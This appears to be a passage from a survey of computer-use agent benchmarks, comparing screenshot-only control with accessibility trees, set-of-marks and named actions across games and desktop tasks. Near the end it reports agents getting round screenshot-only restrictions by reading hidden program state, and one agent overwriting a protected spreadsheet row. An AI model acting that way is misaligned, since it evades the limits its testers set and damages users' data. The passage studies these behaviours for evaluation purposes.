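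The results for *Slay the Spire* are less certain, because each model played only three times in each regime. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored 2.0 in all three direct-control games, so they probably got stuck at the same early point. Qwen3-VL-8B scored about the same with named actions (11.7) as without them (11.6). Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 4.4 to 37.6, but with a standard deviation of 23.2.

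In *Plants vs. Zombies*, speed mattered more than the kind of action, because the game keeps running while the model generates its next move. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues paused the game, the average score of two slower models that reason at length rose from about 35 to about 85, with named actions in both cases. That gain of about 50 points compares with 15.6 points from named actions. GameWorld pauses its games by default, which removes this problem from its main scores.

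Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute the gap between the two regimes to grounding, meaning that the models can plan but can't turn their plans into precise coordinates. This fits the pattern across *Tic-Tac-Toe* and *Angry Birds*. But a named action can also combine several steps. An agent that clicks may have to select a plant and then a square on the lawn, and it can get the order wrong as well as the position. The scores don't distinguish between choosing the wrong coordinates and not knowing which inputs the game expects.

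GameVerse also provides a complete set of four conditions, although its extra information is advice about strategy and not a description of the screen. After a failed attempt, the model watches a recording of its own play and an expert's video, and writes itself some tips. It then tries again with the tips in its prompt. Averaging the printed scores over the same four models and four games gives:

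| | Direct control | Named actions |
|---|---|---|
| No tips | 33.5 | 50.5 |
| Tips | 37.7 | 58.6 |

On average, the tips raised scores by 4.2 points under direct control and 8.2 with named actions, an interaction of about 4 points. Most of this interaction comes from *Angry Birds*, where the tips added 6 points under direct control and 19 with named actions. One tip was to aim for the central support pillar, which is of little use to an agent that can't hit it. In *Tic-Tac-Toe* and *Slay the Spire*, the tips helped no more with named actions than without them, so the average interaction would be a poor guide to any single game.

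### Text that also says where to click

Xie and colleagues presented the screen in four ways in OSWorld. Comparing a plain screenshot with a screenshot plus the accessibility tree comes closest to isolating the effect of extra information, because the agent acts through coordinates and keys in both. In the set-of-marks condition, the agent receives the names and text of the controls without their positions, and can refer to a control by its number. In the fourth condition, the agent receives the tree without a screenshot. The table shows success rates in percent on the 369 tasks.

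| Model | Screenshot | Screenshot and tree | Set-of-marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 5.3 | 12.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.0 | 11.2 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.4 | 5.1 | 7.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 5.8 | 3.5 | 1.1 |

These scores are from 2024 and don't measure what agents can do now, but they show that the same text can affect models very differently. It more than doubled the scores of GPT-4V and GPT-4o, and chance would produce gains that large only about once or twice in a thousand comparisons. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score barely changed. Gemini Pro Vision's score fell, but the drop could easily be due to chance.

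GPT-4o scored 11.4% with the accessibility tree alone, about the same as with the tree and a screenshot, so the tree's text contained whatever the model needed for the tasks it could do.

But the tree also lists each control's position and size, so the agent can work out where to click without finding the target in the picture. Adding the tree therefore gives the agent more information and also removes most of the grounding problem. Isolating the effect of the information would require a tree without positions and sizes, which none of the four conditions includes.

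Sun and colleagues used the same four conditions for 169 tasks in software for algebra, biochemistry, maps, theorem proving, astronomy and scientific writing. They report success rates by field, which convert into these numbers of completed tasks:

| Model | Screenshot | Screenshot and tree | Set-of-marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15 | 42 | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | 29 | not reported |
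| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18 | 26 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 24 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 | 21 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22 | 20 | 8 |
| InternVL3-78B | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B completed more tasks than GPT-5 with a screenshot alone, but fewer than half as many with the tree. Sun and colleagues attribute Qwen's strong result with screenshots to its skill at operating graphical interfaces, which would also explain why the tree did not help it. InternVL3 gained almost nothing from the tree either, but it did badly in every condition, so a lack of information was probably not its main problem. Sun and colleagues' overall percentages suggest that the tree made InternVL3 worse, but its screenshot score appears to have been swapped with that of the model in the next row. The results by field show that InternVL3 gained one task.

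Another experiment by Sun and colleagues helps show what GPT-4o gained from the tree. In four of the six fields, they had GPT-4o plan from screenshots alone while a small second model, GUI-Actor-7B, found each target. GPT-4o's average success rate in those fields was 20.4% with this help, compared with 0.8% when it found the targets itself from screenshots and 16.6% when it found them itself with the tree. Help with finding targets therefore raised GPT-4o's success rate at least as much as the tree did, without giving it any of the tree's text.

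This doesn't prove that the tree helped only with pointing, since the second model, like Jedi, may also have made up for vague plans. The result also depended heavily on which model did the pointing, and the average was only 1.6% with UGround-V1-7B.

GPT-5's gain looks different, because 22 of the 27 additional tasks it completed with the tree were in algebra and biochemistry, where agents can often type commands as well as click. It gained only three in maps and astronomy, the fields with the most clicking. If the tree had mainly helped GPT-5 to aim, the larger gain would more likely have been in those two fields. The tree may instead have helped it to read the program's state exactly and check the results of its commands. The tree may also contain little about maps and star charts, which are pictures, so it couldn't help much with those tasks in any way.

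The set-of-marks results show that more help is not always better. When models already had the tree with its positions, replacing coordinates with numbered elements lowered the score of every model that Sun and colleagues tested both ways. GPT-4o fell from 24 tasks to 6. In OSWorld, the same change helped two models and hurt three. Xie and colleagues suggest that it can hurt because a crowded screen, such as a spreadsheet, produces so many boxes that they get in the way, and because some tasks need a click at a point that no box represents.

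### Supplying the true state

Text from a detector or an accessibility tree can be wrong or incomplete, so a small gain from it may mean only that the text was poor. Oracle perception removes this uncertainty by giving the agent facts from inside the program. If the agent has the same actions available with and without these facts, the difference in score measures how much imperfect perception hurts its performance.

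In one *Tic-Tac-Toe* error in GameVerse, a model decided to complete a line by playing B2, which it described as empty although its own X was already there. If the prompt had stated "B2: X" and the model had still chosen B2, its reasoning would have been at fault. If it had chosen a legal move instead, the original mistake would have been one of perception.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues list lmgame-Bench, BALROG and Orak among the game benchmarks that give models the state as text. All three use named actions. lmgame-Bench, which covers six games, has separate switches for help with perception, memory and reasoning. Changing only the perception switch shows how much the extra information helps an agent that already has named actions. StarBench makes the same comparison when it adds OCR. V-MAGE, which has five games, also uses named actions but gives the model only images, so its scores belong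 with the named-action scores from GameWorld and GameVerse.

BALROG provides evidence that images can hurt performance when the text is good enough. Ouyang and colleagues note that models did worse when images were added to its text descriptions. In OSWorld, GPT-4o gained nothing from a screenshot once it had the accessibility tree. In ScienceBoard, however, it completed 13 tasks with the tree alone and 24 when it also had a screenshot. Scientific programs display molecules, graphs and maps that a list of controls doesn't describe.

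The difficulty with oracle perception is deciding what to tell the agent. In *Minesweeper*, the program's true state includes the location of every mine. An agent that received all of it would have no puzzle left to solve. The text should contain only what a careful person could read from the screen, so someone has to choose the facts separately for each program.

The state that a benchmark already collects for scoring is rarely suitable as extra information for the agent. GameWorld reads 233 state values across its games and uses them only to measure progress. Its example for a *Super Mario* game includes Mario's position, his coins and the number of enemies still alive, but the fields for the level's layout and the enemies' positions are empty. An agent given this text would know that five enemies remained but not where they were. It would also know its exact progress through the level,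 which the screen doesn't show. If the text didn't improve an agent's results, a tester would learn little about how well the agent reads the screen.

Access to the software is another limit. GameWorld's designers added code to each browser game to expose its state, and Sun and colleagues modified and recompiled some of their scientific programs for the same purpose. Outsiders normally can't do this with a commercial game, which is one reason StarBench had to rely on OCR.

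### Why StarBench's gap is large and GameWorld's is small

GPT-4o-mini's 36 wins in StarBench required text as well as named actions. GameWorld never added text, so the comparable StarBench result is the 13 wins with named actions and no text, a gain of 32.5 percentage points. StarBench and GameWorld still seem to disagree, because named actions changed GameWorld's average score by only 0.2 points. But named actions added 30 points in *Angry Birds*, which is close to the StarBench gain.

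The remaining difference has several plausible causes. A StarBench agent has to hit buttons and enemies in a busy scene, while most GameWorld agents only press keys. GameWorld's prompts also explain what the keys do, but StarBench's direct-control agents got no such hints.

The scoring also widens the gap. StarBench counts a boss fight only if the agent wins, while GameWorld gives partial credit, so the same improvement in control would usually change StarBench's win rate more than GameWorld's progress score.

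The models also differ in age. GPT-4o-mini is from 2024, and the five models in GameWorld are from late 2025 and early 2026. Newer models probably click better and so need less help, but only *Minesweeper* tests this in GameWorld, which isn't enough to confirm it. Running the GameWorld models on *Angry Birds*, or on StarBench's battles with named actions and no text, would show how much the gap has narrowed.

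GameWorld is good evidence that named actions add almost nothing when the agent controls a program with a few keys whose functions it already knows. It is poor evidence about office software or games full of small targets, for which the GameVerse and ScienceBoard results are more relevant. Extra text is most likely to matter when the screen contains small or dense information that the model misreads, as in StarBench, or when the text supplies positions that the model can't find on its own, as it seems to have done for GPT-4o.

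## Do the two regimes rank models in the same order?

The two regimes often rank models differently. In a 2025 test on office software, GPT-4.1 came last of six models when it had only a screenshot and first when it also had a list of the controls. Tests of complete tasks in 2026 show smaller changes. On short web tasks, one model fell from second place to last while the other five kept their order, and on long Windows tasks the top two models stayed the same. A ranking from one regime is therefore weak evidence about the other, especially for models that click badly.

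### A reversal in Word, Excel and PowerPoint

In GUI-360's action-prediction test, a model sees one moment from a recorded run and must predict the next action. In the screenshot version, the model gives coordinates for its clicks. In the assisted version, it gets a set-of-marks screenshot and a list of elements from the accessibility data, and it answers with an element's number and name. A step counts as correct only if the model chooses the right kind of action, gets the details right, and correctly reports whether the task is finished.

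In a separate grounding test, the model receives the recorded agent's written reasoning for the step and has to give only the point to click. The table shows the results of both tests and each model's rank in action prediction.

| Model | Grounding | Next action, screenshot alone | Next action, marks and list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 82.3% | 50.1% (1st) | 25.8% (5th) |
| o3 | 30.0% | 17.9% (2nd) | 36.7% (2nd=) |
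| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.8% | 17.5% (3rd) | 14.2% (6th) |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 8.6% (4th) | 34.9% (4th) |
| GPT-4o | 9.4% | 3.1% (5th) | 36.7% (2nd=) |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 2.8% (6th) | 39.2% (1st) |

Of the 15 pairs of models, 11 change order between the two versions. The Qwen model that Mu and colleagues fine-tuned on GUI-360's own examples beats every GPT model by a wide margin on screenshots and loses to all of them when given the list. The test has 26,284 steps, so chance can't explain changes this large.

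These are totals for the three programs. GPT-4o's assisted score for Word alone, 61.4%, doesn't fit its total. If the Word score were right, the total would be about 48%. The printed total implies a Word score of about 33%, close to the scores of the other GPT models. GPT-4o would rank first with a total of 48%, so the order would reverse whichever figure is right.

The screenshot ranking matches the grounding ranking except for two near-ties, which suggests that the screenshot version mostly separates models by how accurately they click. But inaccurate clicking can't fully explain GPT-4o's score of 3.1%. About 19% of the recorded steps are direct commands to the program, such as inserting a table, that require no click. A model that missed every click but got all of these right would score about 19%, so GPT-4o must have failed most of them too.

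Four small models built for computer use beat every general model at grounding: UI-TARS-1.5-7B (62.3%), GUI-Actor-7B (54.5%), UGround-7B (53.9%) and Aguvis-7B (50.5%). Fine-tuning raised UI-TARS to 82.5%. Newer models probably need less of this specialised training to reach a given level. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* gives 70.0% for its 27-billion-parameter model on UI-Vision, a different test of desktop programs.

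### Possible causes

Mu and colleagues measured the reversal but did not test what causes it. Their results for each program offer some clues.

Long element lists probably hurt the small Qwen model. Without fine-tuning, its score hardly changed in Word when it got the list (15.7% to 15.6%) and fell slightly in PowerPoint (25.1% to 22.5%). In Excel, where a screen has about 410 elements, the score fell from 12.8% to 3.6%. GPT-4.1 got the same long lists in Excel, but its score rose from 1.9% to 33.1%, so long lists don't lower every model's score.

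List length is a weaker explanation for the fine-tuned version's losses, because that version also lost 17 points in Word and 22 in PowerPoint. With the list, it chose the right kind of action in 84.8% of steps but got the details right in only 25.9%. For example, it usually chose to click when it should have, but named the wrong element. This may be because it was trained to answer in coordinates and that skill didn't carry over to element numbers.

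Mu and colleagues suggest instead that the accessibility data already supplies much of what a model learns from fine-tuning. That could explain why fine-tuning added less in the assisted version (12 points, compared with 33 without assistance), but not why the fine-tuned model did worse with the data than without it.

The scoring rules also differ. A coordinate is correct anywhere inside the target's box, but an element number and name must match the answer exactly. If the answer is a button and the list also includes the text label inside it, clicking the label and choosing it from the list would both press the button, but only the click counts as correct. The assisted version is therefore stricter for every model, which would change the order only if some models choose such overlapping elements more often than others.

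The answers may also favour two of the tested models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which generated the recorded runs using marks and element lists much like those in the assisted version. Judging by their success rates, GPT-4o produced about 45% of the successful runs and GPT-4.1 about 55%. These models may find it easier to match their own recordings, while a newer model that takes a different, equally good route gets no credit. This could explain why GPT-4.1 ranked above GPT-5 with the list.

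Testers could separate these explanations by fine-tuning one copy of Qwen on coordinates and another on element numbers, shortening the lists, and scoring both copies by where the final click lands.

### Android tasks with and without coordinates

*D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on complete tasks, which avoids the problem of matching a recording. The benchmark has 152 tasks in Android apps for shopping, maps, travel and social media. A rule checks the final state of the app, and people review the verdicts. Each task has a version with an interruption, such as a low-battery warning or a crash.

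Two models did the tasks in two ways. In one, the agent chose its action from the screenshot and took the coordinates from the XML file that describes the app's interface. In the other, it had to work out the coordinates from the screenshot alone.

| Model | Interruptions | With XML | Screenshot only | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | no | 80.26% | 45.33% | 34.9 |
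| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | 68.42% | 41.33% | 27.1 |
| AgentCPM-GUI | no | 59.87% | 56.58% | 3.3 |
| AgentCPM-GUI | yes | 26.97% | 19.74% | 7.2 |

The loss of almost 35% that Chen and colleagues report for Gemini is in percentage points, and it amounts to 44% of the model's original score. AgentCPM-GUI, an eight-billion-parameter model trained to operate phone interfaces, lost only five tasks.

Without interruptions, Gemini leads AgentCPM-GUI by 20 points when given the XML and trails it by 11 points when not. With interruptions, Gemini leads with or without the XML, because AgentCPM-GUI handles them badly. The ranking therefore depends on interruptions as well as on whether the model is given the coordinates.

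The evidence that the ranking reversed is weaker than the evidence that Gemini needed the XML more. Gemini's screenshot-only scores don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 152, but they do for 150 or 75. If the two models were equally good, an 11-point gap would appear by chance about one time in twenty with 150 tasks and about one time in nine with 75. Removing the XML lowered Gemini's score more than the other model's, by a margin far too large to be chance.

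### Complete tasks in 2026

The clearest reversal in newer models comes from the matched comparison in ComponentBench. Guan and colleagues ran six models on 2,910 short web tasks, such as setting a date or moving a slider. Most need only two or three actions from a person. These are the success rates in percent:

| Model | Accessibility tree | Set-of-marks | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6 | 87.1 | 85.4 |
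| GPT-5 mini | 83.1 | 78.5 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 77.0 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1 | 74.7 | 77.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7 | 73.5 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0 | 54.4 | 50.5 |

GPT-5 mini is second with either kind of help and last on pixels. The other five models rank in the same order in all three columns. GPT-5 mini's lead over GPT-5.4 with the tree and its deficit to Qwen on pixels are both small enough to be chance. But it beats Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by 5.4 points with the tree and trails it by 14.4 on pixels, and both gaps are well outside the margin of error.

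A mismatch in coordinate formats probably doesn't explain GPT-5 mini's poor result on pixels. The harness converts the 0 to 1000 scale that the Gemini and Qwen models use, and it passes on the GPT models' pixel coordinates unchanged. GPT-5.4 mini also answers in pixels and did well. GPT-5 mini seems instead to miss its targets often. When it succeeded on pixels, it took on average 3.6 times as many steps as a person. In one failed run, it had to drag "Editor" to another list but picked up "Admin", one row above. Guan and colleagues repeated the pixel test for four of the models on 278 of the tasks, and GPT-5 mini came last both times.

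Guan and colleagues' results also show that a model that locates targets well doesn't necessarily rank high when tested on screenshots. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which hit twice as many of GUI-360's targets as o3, completed only 12.6% of the ComponentBench tasks from pixels. It ran in its own harness and reached the 20-step limit on 87% of the tasks.

The top two models kept their order on long desktop tasks, which is a counterexample to the reversals. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 181 Windows tasks, most of which involve moving information between several programs. Gemini 3 Flash completed 17.1% from screenshots alone, 20.4% with the accessibility tree added, and 13.8% with set-of-marks. Gemini 3 Pro was second each time, with 8.3%, 14.8% and 9.9%. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL-Plus never completed more than 5%, so changes in their order mean little.

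Li and colleagues also gave partial credit for intermediate goals, which separates the weaker models better. By that measure, all five models rank in the same order with a screenshot alone as with a screenshot and tree. One likely reason is that the models wrote the same kind of mouse and keyboard commands in every condition, so the help changed less than it did in GUI-360. The tasks also have difficulties that a list of controls can't remove. On tasks of about equal length, success fell from 46% when the work stayed in one program to 14% when it involved several.

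### A reversal without any extra help

The order of models can reverse even between two tests that both use screenshots and coordinates. In *Harness Tax for GUI Agents*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran eight recent models on 55 OSWorld tasks and changed only the harness. One harness gives models a single computer-use command with coordinates from 0 to 999. Another gives them separate commands for clicking, dragging and typing, with coordinates in pixels.

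In one matched pair of tests, Kimi K3 scored 87.7% with the separate commands and 32.7% with the single command, while Qwen3.8 Flash Next scored 28.9% and 81.6%. The pattern held when Zhao and colleagues averaged over 18 combinations of other settings. The two command formats then differed by 39 points for Kimi and 34 for Qwen.

Much of this is unrelated to seeing the screen or planning. In one task, Qwen had to add an audio file to a presentation. It gave its first click as x=[780], y=[126], but the harness required numbers without brackets. After three invalid answers, the run ended with a score of zero before Qwen had clicked anything. With the other interface, Qwen completed the same task.

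This supports the idea that answer formats contributed to the reversal in GUI-360, where the assisted version changed the format as well as the information. The evidence is indirect, since Zhao and colleagues tested different models and none of their interfaces used element numbers. Still, it shows that testers can't attribute a reversal to perception until they have ruled out the answer format. Formats matter less for some models. Across the middle 80% of the 126 harness configurations, GPT-6 Astra's scores ranged from 84% to 94%, compared with 33% to 91% for Kimi K3.

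### Leaderboards that mix regimes

A leaderboard that mixes the two regimes can make similar models look very different. On GUI-360, o3 scored six times as high as GPT-4.1 on screenshots and was only 2.5 points behind with the list. But a leaderboard that showed GPT-4.1's assisted score, 39.2%, beside o3's screenshot score, 17.9%, would make GPT-4.1 look more than twice as good.

*DSAgentBench* (2026), a test of data-science work on a desktop, uses a screenshot and an accessibility tree in its main experiments, while Shen and colleagues used screenshots alone in OS-Omni. A model's rank may differ between the two leaderboards because of the tree as well as the tasks, which readers can easily overlook when they compare benchmarks.

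Scores within a single paper can also be hard to compare. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 135 hospital administration tasks. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 with Anthropic's own computer-use tools, completed 36.3% from screenshots. A version of Qwen 3.5 that Bedi and colleagues fine-tuned completed 40%, but it had the accessibility tree and a different prompt, and was tested on only 35 of the tasks. The 40% should be compared with Claude's result on those 35 tasks with the same tree, which was about 26%, or five fewer tasks.

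Bedi and colleagues' screenshot ranking also depends on the harness. In the harness that all five models shared, GPT-5.4 completed 8 of the 135 tasks, the fewest of any model. With OpenAI's own computer-use tools it completed 36, more than any model did in the shared harness. Two "screenshot only" scores may therefore not be comparable if they come from different harnesses.

The screenshot ranking is the better guide for choosing a model for a game, a remote desktop or any other program that exposes no list of its controls. An assisted ranking is more useful for a website with well-labelled controls, or for choosing a planner that will work with a separate grounding model. Either ranking is more useful if the test's screens resemble the ones the agent will use. In ComponentBench, GPT-5.4 scored higher from pixels than with the tree on uncluttered pages (86.1% to 81.6%), but lower on moderately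 cluttered ones (72.6% to 82.3%).

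## Do the desktop agents of 2026 still gain from assisted perception?

Desktop agents probably still gain from assisted perception, but on Linux the strongest models have far less to gain than the models of 2024 had. They complete more than 80% of the original OSWorld tasks from screenshots, so help could add less than 20 points. The most detailed evidence of a gain comes from macOS, where one agent's success rate rose from 41% to 50% with accessibility data and OCR. However, the software that supplied this help also pressed buttons for the agent and checked the results, so better perception may not explain the whole gain. The gain has also become harder to measure because agents often write code or type shell commands instead of clicking, which makes a screenshot-only test a poor measure of how well they find things on a screen.

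### Screenshots as the standard input

Most designers of new desktop benchmarks now give agents only screenshots in their main tests. *OS-MAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a set of 416 everyday tasks, leaves out accessibility trees and set-of-marks "for simplicity and broader applicability". OS-Omni (Shen and colleagues) supports accessibility trees, but as "a diagnostic and ablation channel rather than as a privileged oracle", because their coverage and accuracy vary between platforms. An ablation is a test that adds or removes one part to see its effect. OS-Omni uses set-of-marks in the same way. If an agent fails with a plain screenshot but succeeds when set-of-marks lets it name a numbered box, it probably had trouble finding the target.

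In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) wanted to compare agents on speed and cost as well as success. Every agent gets 1920 by 1080 pixel screenshots and acts through the same mouse and keyboard commands, with positions given in pixels. Because the screen and controls stay the same, they argue, changing the agent is "a clean ablation".

Aggarwal and colleagues also checked whether the software delivered each input correctly, and found that 11 of the 94 kinds of input sent by a common method failed. A command to type "<", for example, produced ">". One harness for Gemini models scrolled up on commands to scroll down. They fixed these faults, but other testers may not have noticed them. A tool that presses buttons through the operating system bypasses the mouse and keyboard, so some of the benefit that testers credit to assistance may come from avoiding a broken input method.

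### How far agents get with screenshots

In the original OSWorld tests, published in April 2024, the best screenshot-only agent completed under 6% of the tasks. Xie and colleagues released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on this version by June 2026. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists a score of 86.0% for Claude Fable 5 in August, achieved with no accessibility tree and no separate channel for running code. Both scores are above the human score of about 72%.

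Most of the remaining failures recur on the same tasks, so they don't look like random misclicks. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 OSWorld tasks. It fully completed 87.2% of them on average and 88.0% at least once, which means it failed six tasks in all five runs and succeeded in 218 of 220 attempts at the other 44. A random misclick would usually spoil a task in one run and not in the next. The model may always mistake some control in the six tasks for something else, which a labelled list could fix, or the tasks may have faulty checking scripts, in which case help with perception would make no difference.

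Linux is the easiest desktop system for these agents, perhaps because OSWorld runs on it and developers have had two years to practise on it. The table shows the best screenshot-only result on each platform in OS-Omni, which has 48 tasks per platform.

| Platform | Best agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 95.8% | 74.6% |
| Web | 87.5% | 76.9% |
| Android | 81.3% | 72.6% |
| Windows | 66.7% | 78.4% |
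| macOS | 54.2% | 79.8% |
| iOS | 41.7% | 75.2% |

Assistance has much more room to help on macOS and iOS than on Linux, but it may not improve results there. Besides clicks on the wrong control, Shen and colleagues list lost information, unsaved work and unfamiliar platform conventions among the common errors, and assisted perception might not prevent these.

### Two scores on OSWorld 2.0

Agents do much worse on OSWorld 2.0, which XLANG Lab released in June 2026. Its 108 tasks include filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. A script checks an average of 27 points in each final result.

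This produces two very different scores. Full completion is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every check. The partial score gives credit for each check passed, then averages over the tasks. An agent that passes 26 of 27 equally weighted checks gets a partial score of 96% for that task but no credit towards full completion. At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 20.6% full completion and a partial score of 54.8%. The research group Epoch AI charts full completion, while Steel, which collects published results, ranks agents by partial score, so the same run can look like a failure on Epoch AI's site and a modest success on Steel's.

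Steel's list in late November 2026 includes these results with both scores:

| Agent | Full completion | Partial score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
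| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab |

Simular Sai ranks second by partial score and fourth by full completion. Steel lists only partial scores for GPT-6 Astra (72.6%) and Gemini 4 Argon (69.2%), both on a subset of tasks that run offline. *RSIAgent* (2026) reports that this subset contains 82 of the 108 tasks. Most of the newer figures come from the companies that built the agents. In September, Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) noted that the official leaderboard had not changed since June 25.

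Test conditions can also matter as much as the model. Aggarwal and colleagues tested Muse Spark 1.3 on 52 OSWorld 2.0 tasks and got partial scores of 31.5% to 34.0%, about half of what Meta reported. The tasks and settings differ, but a gap this large suggests that the harness had a big effect.

Poor perception doesn't seem to be the main reason for the low scores. XLANG Lab found that agents mostly carried out individual actions well but forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, and submitted work without checking it. A list of on-screen buttons would do little to help an agent remember its instructions. On the 45 tasks that demand visual or spatial precision, GPT-5.5's partial score was 51.2%, slightly above its overall 49.5%. Opus 4.7 did somewhat worse on those tasks, with 43.9% compared with about 49% overall.

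### Tactile: one list from three sources

*Tactile*, from July 2026, describes software that gives an agent a list of things it can act on. Suppose the agent has to press Send in a chat program on a Mac. Tactile first collects up to three kinds of evidence:

- **Accessibility data:** a button named "Send", its position, whether it is enabled, and whether other software can press it directly.
- **OCR text:** the word "Send" and the position of the box around it.
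- **Visual regions:** parts of the screenshot where neither of the other sources gives a reliable target, such as a video timeline.

Tactile converts all positions to one coordinate system. If OCR text overlaps an accessible button, Tactile merges them into one entry. If the text lies inside a drawing area that exposes no controls, it remains a separate entry with only a position. Tactile then ranks the entries, favouring those that are visible, enabled, clearly named and relevant to the task, and gives the model a shortened list.

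Shortening the list matters because the full list can be long. In a recorded task in Zoom, the first screen gave 52 candidates after filtering. Later screens had more than 400 elements, with 468 when the date picker was open. Reading the accessibility data took between 0.24 and 0.85 seconds per screen.

When the model chooses an entry, Tactile uses the most direct action available. If the button supports a native press, the operating system activates it without moving the mouse. If only OCR found the target, Tactile clicks the centre of the text. If neither source helps, the model picks a point on the screenshot, as it would under direct control. Tactile then reads the screen again to check, for example, whether a dialog has closed or a box is now ticked.

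### Does Tactile improve success?

OpenAI first tested its coding agent, Codex, on macOS tasks with a limit of 100 steps. It sorted the tasks by whether the important controls had useful accessibility data.

| Accessibility data | Codex alone | Codex with Tactile |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| Poor | 27.8% | 33.3% |
| All tasks | 41.1% | 50.0% |

The percentages fit 62 successes in 151 tasks without Tactile and 75 in 150 with it. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in eight, so the gain is plausible but not firmly established. On tasks with poor accessibility data, Codex's score rose from 10 to 12 of 36, which is too small a change to be good evidence of a gain.

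A second test covered 96 tasks and four agents. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of completed tasks:

| Agent | Good data (74 tasks), alone | Good data, with Tactile | Poor data (22 tasks), alone | Poor data, with Tactile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 34 | 44 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Code | 29 | 38 | 3 | 4 |
| OpenCode | 29 | 35 | 3 | 4 |
| Goose | 36 | 38 | 4 | 4 |

These results are less convincing than they look, because the "with Tactile" score counts a task as solved if the agent succeeded in any of three settings: without Tactile, with Tactile available, or with explicit instructions to use it. The score therefore can't fall below the agent's score without Tactile, and the agent gets two extra attempts at each task.

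Extra attempts can raise a score by themselves. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 20 tasks, and always solves or always fails the rest. One attempt solves 10 of the 20 on average, while the best of three solves 20 × (1 − 0.5³) = 17.5, a gain of 7.5 tasks without any help from Tactile. The four agents gained 11, 10, 7 and 2 tasks. Tactile's developers call the score an upper bound, and these gains may be far above the true benefit.

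Even a firm gain would not show that the agents saw the screen better. Tactile supplies a list of targets, replaces some clicks with native presses, and adds checks after actions, and its developers did not test these parts separately. They could separate them by first giving the agent the list but making it click with the mouse, then adding native presses, then adding the checks. The larger gain on programs with good accessibility data doesn't show which part helped, since good data improves all three.

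The baseline in *Tactile* may not be pure direct control either. The paper describes it only as the agent without Tactile's tools, and coding agents such as Codex can normally run shell commands.

### How an agent can avoid the screen

A screenshot-only test controls what the harness sends to the model, but the agent may find other ways to read and change the computer. An agent that has to correct 28 cells in a spreadsheet could click each one, or it could open a terminal with a keyboard shortcut, type a short script that edits the file, and read the result in the next screenshot. The script obeys the usual rules of direct control, because the agent still sees only screenshots and sends only mouse and keyboard input, but it requires hardly any clicking on precise targets.

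Typed commands can hide poor clicking. An agent that lands 95% of its clicks has a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of getting through a 30-click task without a miss. If it replaces 28 of those clicks with typed commands, the chance rises to about 90% (0.95²). The agent would do much better on the test without being any better at locating buttons.

Agents on OSWorld 2.0 often work through code, files and program interfaces instead of the graphical interface. XLANG Lab gave every model screenshots, but GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its activity to these other methods. Claude Opus 4.7 devoted about 37% to them and about 37% to the graphical interface. Across the models that XLANG Lab analysed, clicks made up 27.4% of actions and terminal commands 24.7%. These figures come from one run per model on this benchmark, so they may not hold elsewhere.

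Agents sometimes obtain assisted perception on their own. XLANG Lab examined 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and in about 14% of them the agent extracted hidden information from a program, for instance by using a browser's programming interface to read a page's internal state. Screenshot-only tests are meant to exclude this kind of data. In about a third of the runs, the agent bypassed the visible interface in some way.

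Editing files with code has risks too. In one task, the agent had to add approved purchases to a workbook while new instructions arrived by chat. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying XML and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 used the program's graphical interface and kept the workbook intact, but missed one of the approvals.

*Programming with Pixels* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) compared visual control with direct access on software engineering tasks. Agents that operated a code editor only by sight did much worse than specialised coding agents. When the same agents could also edit files directly and run shell commands, many came close to the specialists. A tester who saw only the second result could easily mistake skill at coding for skill at using an editor.

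Shen and colleagues try to close these routes in OS-Omni. On desktop systems, the agent writes small Python programs that can move the mouse, press keys, wait and repeat actions, but can't import modules for running commands or handling files. This restriction is meant to ensure that success "cannot be accidentally laundered through an unrelated automation API". An agent can still type commands into a terminal window, so the instructions for Windows also forbid opening one.

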